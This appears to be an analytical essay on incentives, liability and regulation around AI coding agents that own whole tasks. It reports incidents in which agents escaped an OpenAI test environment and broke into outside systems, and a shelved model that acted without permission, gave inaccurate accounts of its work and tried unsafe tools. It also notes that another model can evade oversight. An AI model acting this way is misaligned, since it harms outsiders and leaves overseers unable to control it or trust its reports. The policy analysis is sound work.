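Badly behaved agents have already harmed outsiders. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models also accessed an Australian government health website without permission. Neither organisation had any say in OpenAI's precautions. Because these incidents happened in OpenAI's own tests rather than in customers' coding tasks, they show that agents can harm outsiders, but not how often coding agents do.

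OpenAI did bear some of the consequences. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company apologised to Australia and promised to pay for cyber defences there. It may also have lost customers because of the bad publicity. But publicity hurts a company only when people know what happened and who caused it. If an agent misreads a ticket and a thousand customers each lose $15, most will never find out why.

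Liability could fill part of this gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in November that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with a new AI law shouldn't excuse them. He also thinks liability isn't enough by itself. The blogger Zvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and calls liability "a vital tool."

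The cost model shows two reasons why liability can't be relied on to make companies pay for the damage their agents do. First, under a fault-based rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if its agent did a lot of damage. Second, courts might come to treat whatever most companies do as reasonable care, so if most let agents approve routine changes, injured outsiders would struggle to win.

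The other reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Imagine a start-up with $1 million whose agent could cause $100 million of damage. If letting the agent own whole tasks adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of that damage to each change, it adds $5,000 to the expected damage but at most $50 to the start-up's expected loss. If ownership also saves an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, the start-up chooses ownership. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk, but they would have the same trouble measuring rare failures as everyone else.

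Liability therefore works best for ordinary software faults at companies with money to lose, and worst for the disasters that most worry AI safety researchers. A bank that might owe millions for a payments error, for example, has good reason to keep people writing specifications and checking consequences, whatever its competitors do.

Governments can also act before any harm occurs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulations shape what markets reward, and that leaving a few technology companies to race for market share invites the worst outcomes. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will remain. So the argument's premises describe a market under particular laws. A legislature could change those laws, though it would probably want to know the cost first.

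### What an economy of tools would give up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work, while in Agent World it can replace them completely and companies can make as many copies as they can afford to run.

Both worlds use a standard equation for economic output:

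*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *N*)^(1−α)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *N* is the amount of labour, and α is capital's share of output, about one third. In Tool World, *N* includes only people, and AI contributes by helping researchers improve *A*. In Agent World, *N* is the number of people plus ω times the number of AI agents, where ω is how much work an agent does compared with a person. Sytsma tried values of ω from 1 to 10. If there were as many agents as workers and each did one person's work, labour would double and output would be multiplied by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59%, even with no change in technology or other capital. Agents also do research, so technology improves faster. The number of agents depends on investment in computers, so population no longer limits growth.

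Sytsma ran many simulations with different assumptions about computing costs and other factors. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large. A steady advantage of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, so a minority of simulations with explosive growth probably account for much of the 3.6 figure. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations.

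These results depend on the generous assumptions that agents are safe and do what people want, and that companies adopt them without social disruption or political resistance. The model also assumes that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker and can substitute perfectly for one. Sytsma intends the results as an upper bound on the benefits. They can't show that giving up the narrow design would be worthwhile, because the model leaves out the harm that the design is meant to prevent.

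Sytsma uses the model to estimate roughly what benefits would justify caution. Staying in Tool World until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. That is a huge sum, but avoiding the risk of a large enough disaster would justify it. For example, a 10% chance of losing 12 years' output has an expected cost of 1.2 times annual GDP.

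Tool World is probably too pessimistic about tools. In it, AI adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth on average. A narrow implementer that writes nearly all of a company's code might add more, even though people still decide what to build.

Sytsma also found that partial automation brought little of the gain. Growth barely improved when agents made up 10–50% of researchers, but once they made up more than 90%, the growth advantage exceeded 15 percentage points a year by 2045. This resembles Amdahl's law, since the remaining people limit the overall pace until almost none are left. It suggests that keeping people in charge of software decisions would reduce growth fairly little today but much more if AI took over nearly all other research work, so the pressure to remove the last people would be greatest when the agents were most powerful.

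### Companies that held back

The claim that no seller can hold back alone was tested directly in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks. But according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

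These faults matter a great deal in an AI that owns whole tasks, because people who no longer read every line depend on it to stay within its limits and report honestly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain finds it hard to train an agent that pushes through obstacles and also stays within its permitted scope. In the cost model, a more persistent agent saves more hours but also raises the chance of failure.

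OpenAI had strong reasons to release it anyway. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was competing with Anthropic and with Meta, whose own agent had been downloaded millions of times that month. So a company under heavy commercial pressure can hold back a more capable model.

OpenAI rejected the model for a few weeks but held back very little else, and it offered customers agents with more ownership of tasks than before. The day after shelving the model, it launched Dots, its always-on agents, using the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman and other executives assured users that GPT-6 Astra was much better aligned, though OpenAI has warned that it, too, can sometimes evade human oversight. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

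The shelving is also weak evidence about how companies handle harm to outsiders. A model that deceives its users mainly hurts paying customers, so competition gives a company good reason not to sell it. A harder test is whether a company will accept a cost when most of the benefit goes to people who buy nothing from it.

Anthropic's recent decisions come closer to that test. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right. Investors don't seem to have punished the latest decisions. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares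 rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's rise is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons.

Amodei believes companies can compete on safety in a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Customers can sometimes have the same effect. Zvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. A bigger problem for the narrow design is that both recruits and customers would have to want it. Engineers who enjoy working with powerful agents may not see restrictions on those agents as a reason to join a company.

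Amodei doesn't rely on voluntary restraint either. An earlier essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. The November essay outlines binding rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes five parts:

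- companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally
- government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block dangerous ones
- independent evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's
- a "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- the law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

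Amodei's reason is close to the fifth premise. He argues that even if most companies behave safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own choices illustrate the difficulty, since it waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, while Amodei suggests that the law might require 60 to 90 days. If a company believed it could safely wait longer than its competitors, it would have less need for such a law.

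Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Karpf pointed out after the September essay that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and rules that slow everyone could protect its lead. This interest is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the argument about defection wrong. Critics also call the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a law with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

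A company could follow all five parts of Amodei's proposal and still sell a coding agent that interprets tickets, judges consequences and merges its own changes. Anthropic itself launched Claude Ship, which lets an AI approve routine changes, a week before the essay appeared. The speed limit comes closest to the narrow design, because it keeps a new model from building its successor until people have had time to study it. That is also the kind of software work where a mistake could spread furthest. The proposal supports the view that competition makes restraint difficult, but it would not directly protect the narrow implementer.

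### Losing customers and losing safety

The competition argument is fairly strong for ordinary tickets. A failure usually does little harm, each request needs new decisions, and agents are getting better at making them. A seller whose agent always required a full specification would probably lose those customers. The argument is weaker for repetitive work, where one specification covers thousands of changes, and for companies that would themselves bear large losses from a failure.

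Anyone who concludes that narrowness fails as a safety design must also show that it doesn't protect the people who keep using it, or that they lose that protection when others stop. Whether they lose it depends on the kind of harm. If a bank has people check every change to its payment system, its customers are safer even if every other bank hands the job to an agent. But if one company's agents could spread across the internet and attack everyone, careful companies can't protect even their own customers by keeping their agents narrow. Nearly everyone would have to use the design to prevent that kind of harm, which is a reason to require it by law if it works, rather than evidence that it doesn't work.

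A narrow product can also sell well without protecting anyone if another model makes its decisions, as in Devin Fusion. A law requiring narrow implementers would therefore have to define who may write the specification and judge the consequences. Otherwise, companies could comply by having a second model do both.
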